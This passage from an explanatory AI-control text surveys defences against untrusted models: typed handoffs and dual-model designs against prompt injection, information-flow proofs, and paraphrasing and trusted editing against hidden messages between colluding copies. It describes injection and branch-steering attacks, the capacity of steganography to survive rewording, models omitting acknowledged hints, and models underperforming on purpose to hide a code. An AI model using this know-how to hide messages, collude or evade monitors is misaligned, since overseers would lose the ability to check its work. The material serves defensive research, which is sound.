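Monitors can also fail to use available evidence. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), two models read gpt-oss-20b's reasoning and tried to predict whether it was about to leak a secret. The researchers masked the secret itself. A monitor's score was the chance that it would rank a leaking case above a harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. The two monitors scored 0.60 and 0.36. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity, scored 0.93 on the same stretches of reasoning. Hiding the reasoning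 from those two monitors would barely have hurt their predictions. A company that can run a probe on its untrusted model may get much of the evidence without letting a monitor read the model's arguments.

### Conclusions without arguments

The company could hide the comments and the reasoning behind the patch's description, and show the judge only a conclusion, such as "bug fixed, no change to who can log in". This leaves very little room for persuasion, but it also gives the judge very little information for assessing the patch.

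An honest model with a good patch and a hostile model with a bad one will both send that sentence. If they are equally likely to send it, reading it should not change how suspicious the judge is. Ought's experiment with film reviews supports this, since judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. An argument is useful as evidence because it is usually harder to argue well for a false claim than for a true one, and because the judge can check each step.

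*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) measures how often a model's final answer omits something its reasoning acknowledged, though the models tested were not hostile. Researchers added misleading hints to questions and looked at cases where the hint had influenced the model. In 55.4 percent of the cases where the reasoning acknowledged the hint, the final answer did not mention it. The figure was above 90 percent for two of the models, though for one of them this was partly because answers were cut off. Cases where only the answer mentioned the hint made up 0.5 percent. In 11.8 percent of the influenced cases, neither the reasoning nor the answer mentioned the hint, so showing the monitor everything would not have been enough.

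*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap in small models that run the same layers several times before producing each token. Monitors that saw only the final answers did much worse than monitors that saw the reasoning. In several examples, the answers became shorter as the number of loops rose and no longer explained how a cue in the question had affected them. The researchers had asked for a brief explanation, and the reasoning still described this effect. They chose these examples as illustrations and did not take them as signs of deliberate concealment.

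A bare conclusion is safest to use when the company can check it without the model's help. The company can check "bug fixed" by rerunning the login test that failed before. No such test exists for "no back door", because a back door opens only for somebody who knows how to use it, so a judge needs the code to rule one out.

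## Replacing free text with fixed choices

When a company hides text from a judge, the judge also loses the evidence in it. The company can avoid some of that loss by letting one model read everything and restricting what it may pass to the model that acts. Software developers devised this arrangement to defend against prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in an email or a web page. They did not design it for cases where the model itself is the attacker.

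### A model that reads and a model that acts

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) divides an AI assistant into two models. The *privileged model* takes requests from the user and can use tools, for example to send email, but never reads text from strangers. The *quarantined model* reads that text but has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes data between them.

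Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email:

1. The privileged model tells the controller to fetch the email and store it as $VAR1.
2. It then asks for a summary of $VAR1.
3. The controller gives the quarantined model the actual text, stores the summary as $VAR2, and tells the privileged model only that the summary is ready.
4. The privileged model tells the controller to show the user $VAR2, and the controller fills in the text.

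The privileged model receives only these names, not the text of the email or the summary. If the email contains an instruction to delete the user's messages, that instruction reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot delete anything. The instruction could still spoil the summary, and Willison warned that a spoiled summary might trick the user into pasting private data into a stranger's website. He called his solution "pretty bad", partly because one programming mistake that let text through to the privileged model would undo the protection.

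Willison expected that the quarantined model might "go rogue at any moment", so the design is much the same whether a stranger's email corrupted the model or the model was hostile from the start. A company can use its untrusted model as the quarantined model and a trusted model as the privileged one.

Unreadable variables are enough only if the next step does not depend on what they contain. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) call a task *data independent* if one fixed sequence of actions solves it whatever the data are. Forwarding the three latest emails to a colleague is data independent, but completing today's items on a to-do list is not, because the assistant has to know what the items are. Fixing the login bug isn't either, since a privileged model that learns nothing about the bug can only guess what to change.

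Willison's one exception lets the privileged model see an answer from the quarantined model if software has checked that the answer is one of a fixed set of categories.

### Numbers, yes-or-no answers and vetted lists

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, built a general method on the same idea. Their quarantined model may send the privileged model four types of data:

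- whole numbers
- decimal numbers
- yes-or-no values
- choices from a list that the designer has vetted in advance

Jacob and colleagues call a collection of such values a *handoff*. Free text can still travel in variables that the privileged model cannot read. Most model providers can force a model's output into a given format, which enforces the types. Jacob and colleagues reason that an instruction needs free text, which none of the four types contains. A number can still be wrong, but it can't contain an instruction to delete a file.

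They tested the method on three agents, each of which they built once with the defence and once without.

The shopping agent searches an online store for a product that matches the user's request, looks at product pages and buys something. The researchers used WebShop, a simulated store with about 1.2 million products. WebShop has no customer reviews, so GPT-4o wrote some. The attacker added an instruction to one review of the product the agent should have bought, to steer the agent away from it.

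In the defended version, the quarantined model reads each review and returns two whole numbers from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is to the product. Each number has 11 possible values, so the quarantined model can send one of 11 × 11 = 121 messages per review, or about 6.9 bits. The agent then takes the median of each score across the reviews. The privileged model sees only the two medians, the number of reviews, and the rest of the product page.

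Giving the privileged model only the two medians narrows the channel further. The scores of ten reviews could carry 69 bits if the model received them all. A median of whole numbers from 0 to 10 is always a multiple of 0.5, so it has 21 possible values, and two medians carry at most 8.8 bits however many reviews there are.

A single hostile review also has little effect on a median. If eight honest reviews have support scores of 3, 6, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9 and 9, the median stays at 8 whatever score a ninth review gets. But an attacker who writes more than half of the reviews controls both medians. The privileged model still reads the product description as free text, so the defence doesn't protect against a seller who plants instructions there.

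The second agent arranges meetings by email. Its user's calendar contains private details, and in the attack the other person asks for all of them by email. In the defended version, the quarantined model turns the emails into a list of proposed times, chosen from a fixed set of time slots, and puts the meeting description into an unreadable variable. The privileged model compares the proposed times with the calendar and decides what to offer, and a separate model writes the reply. The request for private details never reaches a model that can see the calendar.

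The third agent fixes bugs in open-source software, working from 180 real bug reports. The attacker adds an instruction to create an unrelated file. In the defended version, the quarantined model reads the report, explores the code, and fills in a handoff with three parts:

- one of 52 categories of bug, such as "off-by-one bug"
- one of three sizes of fix
- a list of suspicious pieces of code, each with a file number, a first and last line, and one of eight roles, such as "region suspected to contain the bug"

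The privileged model writes the fix without reading the report. It works from this handoff and a plan that another model wrote based on the handoff.

| Agent | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | Successful attacks, undefended | Successful attacks, defended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

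The small gains in shopping and scheduling are probably noise, since they amount to three more requests out of 500 and one more meeting out of 100. But the defended agent fixed far fewer bugs, 81 instead of 123.

The difference comes from how much of the useful information fits into the permitted types. A shopper mainly needs to know whether a reviewer liked the product, which a score expresses almost completely. A scheduler needs to know when the other person is free, which a list of times expresses almost completely. A bug report may also explain how to reproduce the error and what the program should have done instead. "Off-by-one bug, file 212, lines 40 to 52" shows the privileged model where to look but not what behaviour users expect. Jacob and colleagues attribute the loss to this missing context, even though they had tested their handoff extensively before choosing it.

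A company could use the same design to fix its login bug. The strong untrusted model would find the faulty code, and the weaker trusted model would write the patch. The results might be worse than 45 percent, because Jacob and colleagues used the same strong model, GPT-5.2, in both roles. But if the company's own staff wrote the bug report, the trusted model could safely read it, which would restore most of the missing context.

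### Few messages, or messages that nobody obeys

The method combines two protections that are easy to confuse. The quarantined model has few possible messages to choose from, which limits the channel's capacity, and the reader will not interpret any of them as an instruction. A message set can have either property without the other.

| What the reader receives | Possible messages | Could it read like an instruction? |
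| --- | --- | --- |
| A yes-or-no value | 2 | No |
| One of 16 pages written in advance | 16 | Yes, if the vetting missed something |
| Two scores from 0 to 10 | 121 | No |
| Any combination of 63 time slots | 9 × 10^18 | No |
| A whole number of any size | No limit | Only if the reader decodes it |
| Twenty words of free text | About 10^135 | Yes |

A whole number with no upper limit can encode any amount of text, even though it does not look like an instruction, because computers store text as numbers. Twenty characters fit into a number of at most 49 digits. A long list of small numbers can also encode text, and a model that turned the numbers back into letters would be reading free text again. Jacob and colleagues cap the length of lists for this reason. A designer should also give each number a fixed range, like that of the shopping agent's scores.

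The bug-fixing handoff can carry much more information than its format suggests. The category and the size of the fix carry 7.3 bits. In a project with 2,048 files of 1,024 lines each, every suspicious piece of code adds up to 34 bits: 11 for the file, 10 for each of the two line numbers and 3 for the role. With three pieces, the handoff can carry about 109 bits. That is more than the 100 bits of free text that Christiano felt quite unsafe about, and far too many for the counting bound to guarantee anything. The handoff is safe from injected instructions only because line numbers don't read as instructions to the model that receives them.

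Costa and colleagues rely on capacity instead. Their system, FIDES, labels each piece of data with its source and type, and ranks the types by how much information they can carry, from yes-or-no values to choices from a list to text. A company's policy can let a yes-or-no answer about a stranger's email affect an important action but bar text from the same source, because the yes-or-no answer limits the email's influence to one bit. By this standard, a whole number with no size limit belongs with text. But as Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) point out in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Costa and colleagues left this option switched off in their tests, so the best evidence that typed messages are useful comes from the three case studies.

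Even with restricted types, a message can work as an instruction if its reader shares a code with the sender. Two copies of the untrusted model could share such a code, so the privileged model should not be one of them.

### False answers still get through

Neither protection ensures that the answers are true. Jacob and colleagues exclude misinformation from the attacks they defend against and acknowledge that a false handoff could mislead the privileged model. In the login example, a hostile quarantined model could report a fault in a working password check, and the privileged model might break the check while trying to fix it.

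The harm a false answer can do depends on what it lets the attacker do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes an assistant that finds this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. A separate quarantined model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can trick that model into answering yes, but the attacker gains very little because supplying a real invoice would have the same result.

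The risk is greater when the false value is a bank account number. Girrens and Wang (2026) explain in *SPA* that an agent paying an invoice can follow exactly the steps its user wanted and still send the money to a thief. Their system shows the privileged model only descriptions of stored data, and it can stop untrusted values from reaching sensitive actions. On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for AI assistants, these checks cut the success rate of attacks to zero, but they also cut the share of tasks completed from 53 to 29 percent because many ordinary tasks require an agent to act on outside information.

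The checks also cover stored data, because a false value can cause harm later. For example, an agent may save an invoice on Monday and pay it on Tuesday when the user asks. In tests with several requests in a row, 0.2 percent of attacks got through.

False answers can also affect which steps an agent takes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts the dual-model pattern to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. It builds on CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system in which the privileged model writes a small program before any model reads untrusted data. Willison welcomed CaMeL and said it addressed a flaw in his own design.

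A privileged model that cannot see the screen has to plan for everything that might appear on it. Foerster and colleagues had it write a plan with many branches, such as "if a cookie banner is visible, close it". A quarantined model looks at the screen, and a yes-or-no answer based on what it sees selects the branch. The plans had about 40 branches on average, compared with about four for the text-based tasks in AgentDojo. On a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, agents using this defence kept up to 57 percent of the performance of leading models without it.

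Text on the screen cannot add a step to a plan fixed in advance. But Foerster and colleagues found that false observations can lead the agent into a branch that the plan permits and the user would not want. Each yes-or-no answer carries only one bit, but 40 of them allow about a trillion combinations.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) tested these attacks on 101 tasks, including bank transfers, warehouse logistics and changes to medicine doses. The attacks succeeded 94.4 percent of the time against an ordinary agent and 89.5 percent against a plain dual-model agent. Separating the two models therefore gave almost no protection against attacks that needed no new instructions.

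Their system, COBRA, adds limits to each branch before the agent sees any untrusted data. The limits restrict which websites the agent may contact in that branch. If the company has approved a description of a site, they also restrict which operations the agent may perform there and with what values. Ordinary software checks every outgoing request against these limits. If a task needs a sensitive value that no trusted source can supply, the agent asks the user. COBRA stopped every attack in the benchmark and kept 97 percent of the plain design's success on ordinary tasks.

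The benchmark counts an attack as successful only if the harmful action breaks the limits in force at that point. The absence of successful attacks therefore shows that the software enforces the limits, but not that the limits rule out every harmful choice. For the login code, somebody would still have to specify in advance which changes are acceptable, a task close to the original problem of judging a patch.

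### A judge that returns only a number

The bug-fixing agent also contains a judge. Jacob and colleagues limited what this judge could pass on, whereas companies that worry about persuasion usually limit what a judge reads.

A planner model writes three plans for fixing the bug. It sees the handoff and a clean copy of the code, but never the bug report. The judge reads the plans, the report, the quarantined model's final reasoning and its attempted fix. It compares the plans in pairs and returns only the number of the best one, which carries at most log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.6. Even if the bug report completely corrupts the judge, the judge can pass on only its choice among the three plans.

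By the counting bound, the judge's choice can at most triple the risk of following a fixed plan. The bound covers only the judge's message, however. The planner worked from a handoff that the attacker may have influenced, so a full count has to include every handoff the quarantined model could have sent.

This kind of judge is safest when every option is acceptable. Plans are mostly acceptable if the planner that wrote them never saw the hostile text. But if the judge must choose "accept" or "reject" for a patch from the untrusted model, "accept" may put a back door into the login code.

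The company could instead have the trusted model write three patches and have the strong untrusted model, as the judge, read everything and pick one. Suppose each patch has an independent 30 percent chance of working. At least one would work 66 percent of the time, and a perfect honest judge would always pick a working patch when there was one. A hostile judge would pick a broken patch unless all three worked, so its choice would work only 2.7 percent of the time. The company could detect many of these failures by running its tests, and the untrusted model would not have written any of the code. However, the company would lose the strong model's ability to write patches that the trusted model could not.

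### Guarantees that a computer can check

In 2026, Garby and colleagues stated some of these guarantees formally enough for proof-checking software to verify them. They designed a small programming language, LLMbda, in which every value carries a label such as "untrusted" or "secret". Anything a program computes from an untrusted value is labeled untrusted too.

They proved that the language satisfies a form of *noninterference*. If two runs of a program differ only in their untrusted inputs, the results that are not labelled untrusted have the same probabilities in both runs, except that the untrusted inputs may affect whether the program finishes. They checked the proof in the proof language Lean, and it covers programs that a model writes while the agent is running.

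Strict noninterference would prevent an agent from acting on anything it reads in an email, so the language has a command, "endorse", that relabels a value as trusted. In one example, a quarantined model sorts an email into one of n fixed categories, and the program endorses the category and uses it in the subject line of a reply. The attacker can influence the subject line by at most log₂ n bits and cannot insert its own text. Garby and colleagues proved that endorsing a value this way cannot create a new leak of secret data. An auditor can find each exception to noninterference by searching the program for "endorse".

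They tested an agent written in this language on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, using three models. It resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. They also found a leak in CaMeL. A retry loop outside the part of the system that CaMeL monitors could reveal one bit of a secret each time it ran. Because nothing limited the number of retries, the loop could eventually reveal the whole secret.

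A company that has to let text through may want to measure how much the text affects the result. *GIF* (2026) proposes a way to calculate how much information about one part of a model's input can be observed in its output. A policy could then block only the information flows that exceed a chosen limit, without restricting the model to fixed choices.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) argues that noninterference is the wrong standard for many useful agents. For example, an assistant that answers meeting requests has to tell strangers when its user is free. Noninterference forbids this, even though the user wants it. Dongol instead compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same restrictions but never obeys untrusted text. The agent is *relatively secure* if an attacker can learn nothing from it that they couldn't also learn from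 the reference agent.

If a stranger tricks the assistant into sending the user's calendar, the assistant is still relatively secure as long as a genuine meeting request would have gotten the same calendar, but not if the stranger also gets a password reset code. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues used similar reasoning when they accepted that a file might be disguised as an invoice.

Dongol used the proof software Isabelle/HOL to analyse three dual-model agents that have access to private notes and reply to a stranger's email:

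- The first agent has no labels. It is insecure, because the quarantined model can put the notes into its reply.
- The second agent labels as private anything that depends on the notes, and blocks it. It is secure whatever the quarantined model does, but it blocks honest replies as well.
- The third agent uses the same labels but sends only a 0 or a 1, depending on the quarantined model's answer. Both numbers are public, so they pass the check. It is insecure, because the choice between them can reveal one bit about the notes.

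The third agent's message is as small as possible, and the reader will not mistake it for an instruction. It still leaks data because of how the plan uses the answer, so a designer has to examine the plan as well as the message types. Dongol's definition covers only leaks, so an attack that made the agent weaken a login check without revealing any data would not violate it.

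## Paraphrasing and trusted editing

Fixed choices work for a bug category or a meeting time, but they cannot replace sixty lines of code. If the company has to accept free text or code, it can still change the output before it is used. Paraphrasing rewords the text, mainly to destroy hidden messages. In trusted editing, a trusted model revises the work itself, mainly to remove sabotage.

### The prisoners and the warden

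*Steganography* means hiding a message inside text or data that looks ordinary. Unlike encryption, which conceals the content of a message, it conceals that there is a message.

The standard illustration is the 1983 *prisoners' problem*. Alice and Bob are in prison and want to plan an escape. They can write to each other, but a warden reads every letter and will punish them if anything looks suspicious, so they have to hide the plan in letters about something else. In the login example, Alice is the untrusted model that wrote the patch, Bob is the second copy that reviews it, and the warden is the company.

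The problem grew out of arms control. Simmons (1998) recalls in *The history of subliminal channels* that in 1978 the United States was considering a system to let the Soviet Union verify how many missiles stood in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Each message needed a digital signature to prove it was genuine, but the signatures could also hide a second message. At first they could hide only a couple of bits, but later methods could hide a couple of hundred. Naming one silo out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits. Anderson and Petitcolas (1998) write in *On The Limits of Steganography* that the story about prisoners was a ruse to get academics interested while the real application was still classified.

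A *passive warden* reads the letters and decides whether to deliver them, while an *active warden* also changes them. Anderson, in *Stretching the Limits of Steganography*, gives the example of American postal censors who rephrased telegrams during the Second World War. One censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and the recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?" The two telegrams mean the same thing to an ordinary reader, so the recipient was presumably waiting for a particular word.

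Active wardens have become more attractive because hidden messages are now so hard to detect. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 148 ways to hide messages in text and 60 ways to detect them, and found that most of the detection methods had not yet been adapted to large language models. Some hiding methods leave the statistics of the text exactly as they would be without a message, so no detector that looks only at the text can do better than guess.

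An active warden can disrupt a hidden message without finding it. Similarly, a pirate can make the copyright mark that a publisher has hidden in a recording useless without knowing where it is. Anderson and Petitcolas showed this by randomly deleting some of the samples that make up a digital recording and duplicating about as many others. They could change one sample in 500 of a piece of classical music this way without anyone in their laboratory hearing a difference, and this was enough to disrupt a typical marking scheme.

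Anderson thought an active warden could block hidden messages completely if the warden understood the communication at least as well as the prisoners did and the hidden information separated cleanly from the ordinary content. The warden could then replace the hidden part with noise. In many other cases, the warden can only reduce the capacity of the hidden channel. A trusted paraphraser is usually weaker than the model whose text it rewords, so the company cannot assume that the paraphraser understands the text as well as the model does.

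### What a perfect paraphraser removes

Let M be the hidden message, X the original text, S its meaning and Y the reworded text. A perfect paraphraser picks its words on the basis of the meaning alone, so M can affect Y only by way of S:

M → X → S → Y

The *data-processing inequality* is a theorem of information theory which states that processing a signal cannot increase the information it contains about its source. Here it gives

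I(M;Y) ≤ I(M;S) ≤ H(S)

Paraphrasing removes any information carried by the original wording. The reworded text reveals no more about the hidden message than the original text's meaning does, and that meaning cannot reveal more than its own entropy.

If the untrusted model could give any of 16 explanations for its patch, and could word each in about a million ways, its choice of text could carry 4 bits through the meaning and about 20 through the wording. Perfect paraphrasing would remove the information in the wording, leaving at most 4 bits.

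Perfect paraphrasing is a stronger defence than a random shuffle, which a colluding copy of the untrusted model may be able to undo. A perfect paraphraser discards the original wording, so a reader cannot recover it even if they know every random choice the paraphraser made.

Paraphrasing also improves the counting bound. For a perfectly paraphrased explanation, the company can count 16 meanings instead of 16 million texts. If each meaning would cause a disaster in at most one situation in a million, the risk is at most 0.0016 percent. But most explanations have more than 16 possible meanings, and with a million of them the upper limit is 100 percent, which guarantees nothing. The company also still has to show that each meaning is safe.

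The bound also assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as the same meaning. Fisk, Fisk and colleagues (2003), in *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens*, treated this as a question of how much of a signal its users need. Their *Minimal Requisite Fidelity* is a level of accuracy that is good enough for users but destroys hidden messages. They built a warden that rewrites internet traffic as it passes through a firewall. Technical standards define what each part of this traffic does, so the warden can very reliably eliminate certain hidden channels without breaking the connection. Pictures have no such standards, so a warden can only add as much noise as people will tolerate.

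Code falls in between. The layout of a patch usually has no effect on how it runs, so ordinary software can put every patch into the same layout. But no program can determine in every case whether two pieces of code behave identically, so a rewriter cannot reduce all equivalent patches to one standard version. The meaning of an English explanation is even less settled.

### How much gets through a real paraphraser

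Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, made an early measurement of how close a real paraphraser comes to this ideal. They were mainly worried that a model might hide steps of its reasoning in its own chain of thought and read them back later, but the same measurement applies to messages between copies. It had four steps:

1. A program with access to a language model answered a question and hid a random string of bits in the answer.
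2. A second model paraphrased the answer.
3. A decoder that knew the hiding method tried to recover the bits.
4. GPT-4 compared the answers with reference answers, to show how much quality the hiding and the paraphrasing had cost.

In most experiments, GPT-4 served as the untrusted model and wrote the answers, and GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker model, served as the trusted one and paraphrased them. The questions were 256 general instructions and 254 maths problems. Roger and Greenblatt built the hiding programs by hand and expected them to work better than anything a language model of the time would manage by itself, so that the results would be conservative.

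Before paraphrasing, some methods could hide several bits in an answer without noticeably lowering its quality. Afterwards, the hidden capacity was almost always below 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. Only the methods that damaged the answers most got more than 1 bit through.

On the maths problems, the weak model's paraphrases kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage. They also did better than new reasoning the weak model wrote with GPT-4's final answer as a hint, so the weak model was passing on GPT-4's work and not just solving the problems again. On the open-ended instructions, performance fell by 8 percent. Paraphrasing with the weak model raised the price of an answer by only about 5 percent, but it increased the waiting time by about half.

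At 3 bits per kilobyte, hiding a 256-bit encryption key would take about 85 kilobytes of text, or roughly 14,000 words. Llama 2's answers to the open-ended instructions were about 1,270 characters long and had an average entropy of 783 bits. That entropy is the most anyone could hide in such an answer without changing the model's usual statistics, so a single answer could in principle hold three such keys before paraphrasing.

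The same rate is much less reassuring if two colluding copies of a model need to pass only one bit, which fits into about 330 characters, or a short paragraph. A sixty-line patch of 2,400 characters could carry about 7 bits.

The 7-bit figure may be too low for code, which Roger and Greenblatt did not test and expected to be harder to paraphrase. To remove a signal from the order of two function calls, for example, the paraphraser has to know whether swapping them would break the program, which can require understanding the rest of the code deeply. A weak model may have to leave the order unchanged. They suggested coding standards that leave programmers fewer optional choices, and an evaluator that penalizes text that is unusually hard to paraphrase.

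Average capacity can also be low even when some messages get through intact. Roger and Greenblatt counted how often the decoder recovered the whole message, and estimated capacity as if the message were completely scrambled the rest of the time. For a long message, the result is roughly its length times the share of attempts that succeed. Some of their messages were 30 bits long. If such a message arrives intact one time in 20, their estimate is about 1.2 bits, so an average below 2 bits doesn't rule out an occasional leak of all 30. A company that wants to prevent even a single leak needs to know the success rate as well as the average.

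These numbers come from particular hiding methods and from models that are now old, so they are not a limit on what a current model could do. Roger and Greenblatt warned that future models might find strategies that people would not think of. They also warned that if the best models become much more capable than the best model that is too weak for steganography, paraphrasing with the weaker model might spoil too much of the work.

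### Who can use the text?

In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) proposed measuring hidden messages by their effect on decisions, which a count of bits does not show. If a text contains a private code, the text should help a reader who knows the code more than an equally capable reader who doesn't.

They call the first reader the *receiver* and the second the *sentinel*. Both do the same task twice, once with the text and once without it. The *steganographic gap* is the receiver's improvement minus the sentinel's. Dividing it by the receiver's improvement gives the normalised version:

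normalised gap = 1 − (sentinel's improvement / receiver's improvement)

If the text raises the receiver's accuracy from 50 to 90 percent and the sentinel's from 50 to 60 percent, the gap is 40 − 10 = 30 percentage points. The normalised gap is 30 / 40 = 0.75, meaning that three quarters of the text's usefulness is available only to a reader who knows the code.

This measure suits collusion better than a bit count. A single decisive bit, such as "approve this", can produce a large gap, and a long hidden message produces none if it changes no decision. The measure also doesn't require knowing what innocent text looks like. Older detection methods depend on that knowledge, which is hard to establish for a model's reasoning.

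Anwar and colleagues tested it on a simple puzzle about a coin. A model reads how a series of flips turned out relative to one another and has to work out whether the coin ends up heads or tails. They trained one model to reason about this normally and two others to use private codewords for heads and tails. One of those knew two codewords, and the other knew the same two plus two more. They then gave the reasoning of one model to another:

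| Receiver | Sentinel | Normalised gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four codewords | No codewords | 0.92 |
| Four codewords | Two codewords | 0.29 |
| Two codewords | No codewords | 0.70 |
| No codewords | No codewords | 0.01 |

The gap was close to its maximum of 1 when the sentinel knew none of the four codewords, and close to zero when the two readers were the same model. The sentinel is missing two codewords in both the second and third rows, yet the gaps are very different, so a company would have to measure the gap rather than infer it from the size of the code. Giving an ordinary model more time to think about the reasoning also narrowed the gap, because the model increasingly worked out the codewords by itself.

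A paraphraser can close the gap between how useful a text is to the receiver and how useful it is to the sentinel by making the text less useful to the receiver or more useful to the sentinel. Anwar and colleagues trained a small model to close the gap and penalized any rewording that changed the receiver's answer, so the better strategy was to make the text clearer to the sentinel. The reworded text was much more useful to the sentinel, and the gap almost disappeared. A paraphraser they trained without a reward for reducing the gap did not have this effect.

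The trained paraphraser mostly translates the hidden signal rather than removing it. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, which covers all the information in a text, whether or not a given reader can use it. Rewording cannot add information about the coin, but it can put the existing information into words the sentinel can use. For a company, this may be more useful than erasing the signal, since its monitor could read the messages passed between copies. However, the training relied on puzzles with known answers and on a sentinel that could be compared with a model known to use the code. Nobody has shown that the same training works on patches from a model that may be using an unknown code.

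The gap can also appear without a hidden message, because a less capable sentinel may get less use out of the same text than the receiver does. The measurement will miss messages that concern something other than the chosen task, or that the receiver acts on only later. A model that suspects it is being tested could also perform badly on purpose to hide its advantage.

### The cost of rewording harder

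The 2026 tests by Anwar and colleagues confirm that information carried by a text's content can survive rewording. A company might respond by telling its paraphraser to change the text more.

Researchers tested paraphrasing on summaries of loan applications with two sets of instructions. Under the milder set, the paraphraser was to keep all the details. Under the harsher set, it was to disrupt every possible hidden signal while preserving the content. A model then compared 600 paraphrased summaries from each set with the originals, and found the content intact in 97 percent of the mild paraphrases and 84 percent of the harsh ones. One harsh paraphrase presented a year's expenses as a month's, which made the applicant's spending seem twelve times as high as it was.

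Many of the other errors made applicants look better. Paraphrasing replaced exact figures with vague phrases and dropped details such as high expenses. Anwar and colleagues had a model decide on 2,000 applications from summaries that contained no hidden signal. After the harsh rewording, the share of bad applications it rejected fell from 67 to 59 percent, while the share of good ones it accepted rose from 71 to 74 percent. Overall accuracy fell by only 3 points, which makes the shift towards acceptance easy to overlook. If the same happened to the explanation of a patch, the engineer would get a smoother account with fewer specific claims to check against the code.

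These errors also make paraphrasing an unreliable way to find out whether a model is hiding anything. Anwar and colleagues discuss a test that Anthropic used on Claude Opus 4.6. The developer paraphrases the model's reasoning, then trains one copy of an earlier version of the model on the original reasoning and another on the paraphrases. If the copy trained on the paraphrases performs worse, that suggests the original wording carried something useful.

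If the two copies perform equally well, hidden reasoning may have been absent or may have survived the paraphrasing. If the second copy does worse, the paraphraser may have removed hidden reasoning or damaged ordinary reasoning. The steganographic gap could help distinguish these explanations, because a developer can measure it before and after paraphrasing.

### Editing the patch

Even a perfect paraphraser would not remove a back door from login code, such as a line that lets in one particular username without a password. A trusted editor might remove that line.

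The editor's job is to rewrite the patch so that it fixes the bug and does nothing else. It can replace an unusual password check with a standard one, or delete a line that has no clear purpose, without deciding whether the untrusted model meant harm. When a line is only slightly suspicious, a monitor has to either raise an alarm or let it through, while an editor can rewrite the line so that it is clearly harmless.

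Trusted editing sits between rewording the patch and doing without the untrusted model:

| Who rewrites the patch | What may change | A hidden mark in the wording | A back door |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paraphraser | Everything except what the code does | Probably goes | Stays |
| Trusted editor | Anything, but usually only parts of the patch | Stays in the parts left alone | May go |
| Trusted model that never sees the patch | Everything | Goes | Goes |

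In the last case, nothing from the untrusted model gets through, but the company also gets no benefit from that model's ability. The more an editor changes, the closer the result comes to that case. Light editing preserves more of the untrusted model's work, but it also leaves most of the original wording, including any signal meant for a colluding copy. If a second copy of the untrusted model will review the patch, the company should have the trusted model edit the patch first and then paraphrase the result.

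The company wanted the strong model because the trusted editor is weaker. If the trusted model always knew what the login code should do, it could have written the patch. It will be least likely to change the parts it understands least, where it is also most likely to miss a flaw or introduce one. Suppose 10 patches in 1,000 contain a back door, and the editor removes 8 of them but breaks 5 percent of the honest patches. Two back doors remain, and about 50 good patches no longer work. The company's tests will probably find most of the broken patches, because the faults would show up in ordinary use, but they are much less likely to find the two back doors.

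An editor is also harder to check than a paraphraser. The company can run the original and the paraphrased patch on the same inputs, and any difference in behaviour means the paraphraser made a mistake. An edited patch is allowed to behave differently, so someone has to review each difference to see whether it is a repair or a new fault. The comparison may still be useful because it shows the engineer where to start investigating, for example when the original accepts a login that the edited version refuses.

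### The rewriter has to read everything first

A rewriter placed in front of a judge to protect it from dangerous text is itself exposed to that text, because it has to read all of it before changing any of it. A prompt injection that would have misled the judge reaches the rewriter instead, and a misled rewriter can pass on whatever the attacker wants. Putting another rewriter in front of the first gives the new one the same problem.

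Roger and Greenblatt did not measure attacks on the paraphraser. They assumed that the company would train the paraphraser after the untrusted model was finished, and could therefore train it to resist that model's attacks. This is reasonable for attacks that appear during training, but the company may not see every attack before the system is in use.

The regress matters little for hidden messages between copies. A mark that signals a colluding copy to approve the patch has no effect on a paraphraser that doesn't know the code, so the company only has to make sure that the paraphraser is not another copy.

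Paraphrasing removes only attacks that depend on exact wording. The untrusted model does not need to mislead the rewriter to persuade the judge, because a faithful paraphrase preserves a false argument. An injected instruction such as "ignore the next function" may also survive, since it is still an instruction when reworded.

The regress is therefore most serious for text that can take over the rewriter. If such a text had a 10 percent chance of working on the rewriter and, independently, a 10 percent chance of then working on the judge, the risk would be 1 percent. But models share many weaknesses, and if text that misleads the rewriter nearly always misleads the judge too, the risk stays close to 10 percent.

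One argument for exposing a rewriter to untrusted text, rather than a judge, is that a rewriter is cheap to test. It does one narrow job, and the company can compare its input with its output. Testing for a one-in-a-million failure rate takes 3 million random trials, which would cost $1,200 at 0.04 cents per query, although rewording a page will cost more than that per query. These trials may underestimate how often the rewriter fails against a hostile model, which does not choose its texts at random.

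The company can also run the rewriter like a quarantined model, without tools, network access or any say in whether the patch goes ahead. The worst a corrupted paraphraser could then do to the judge is send it a misleading explanation, which the untrusted model could have done itself. The company would be worse off only if the judge trusted the explanation more because it came from a trusted model. This defence does not work for trusted editing, because the editor writes code that goes into the product.

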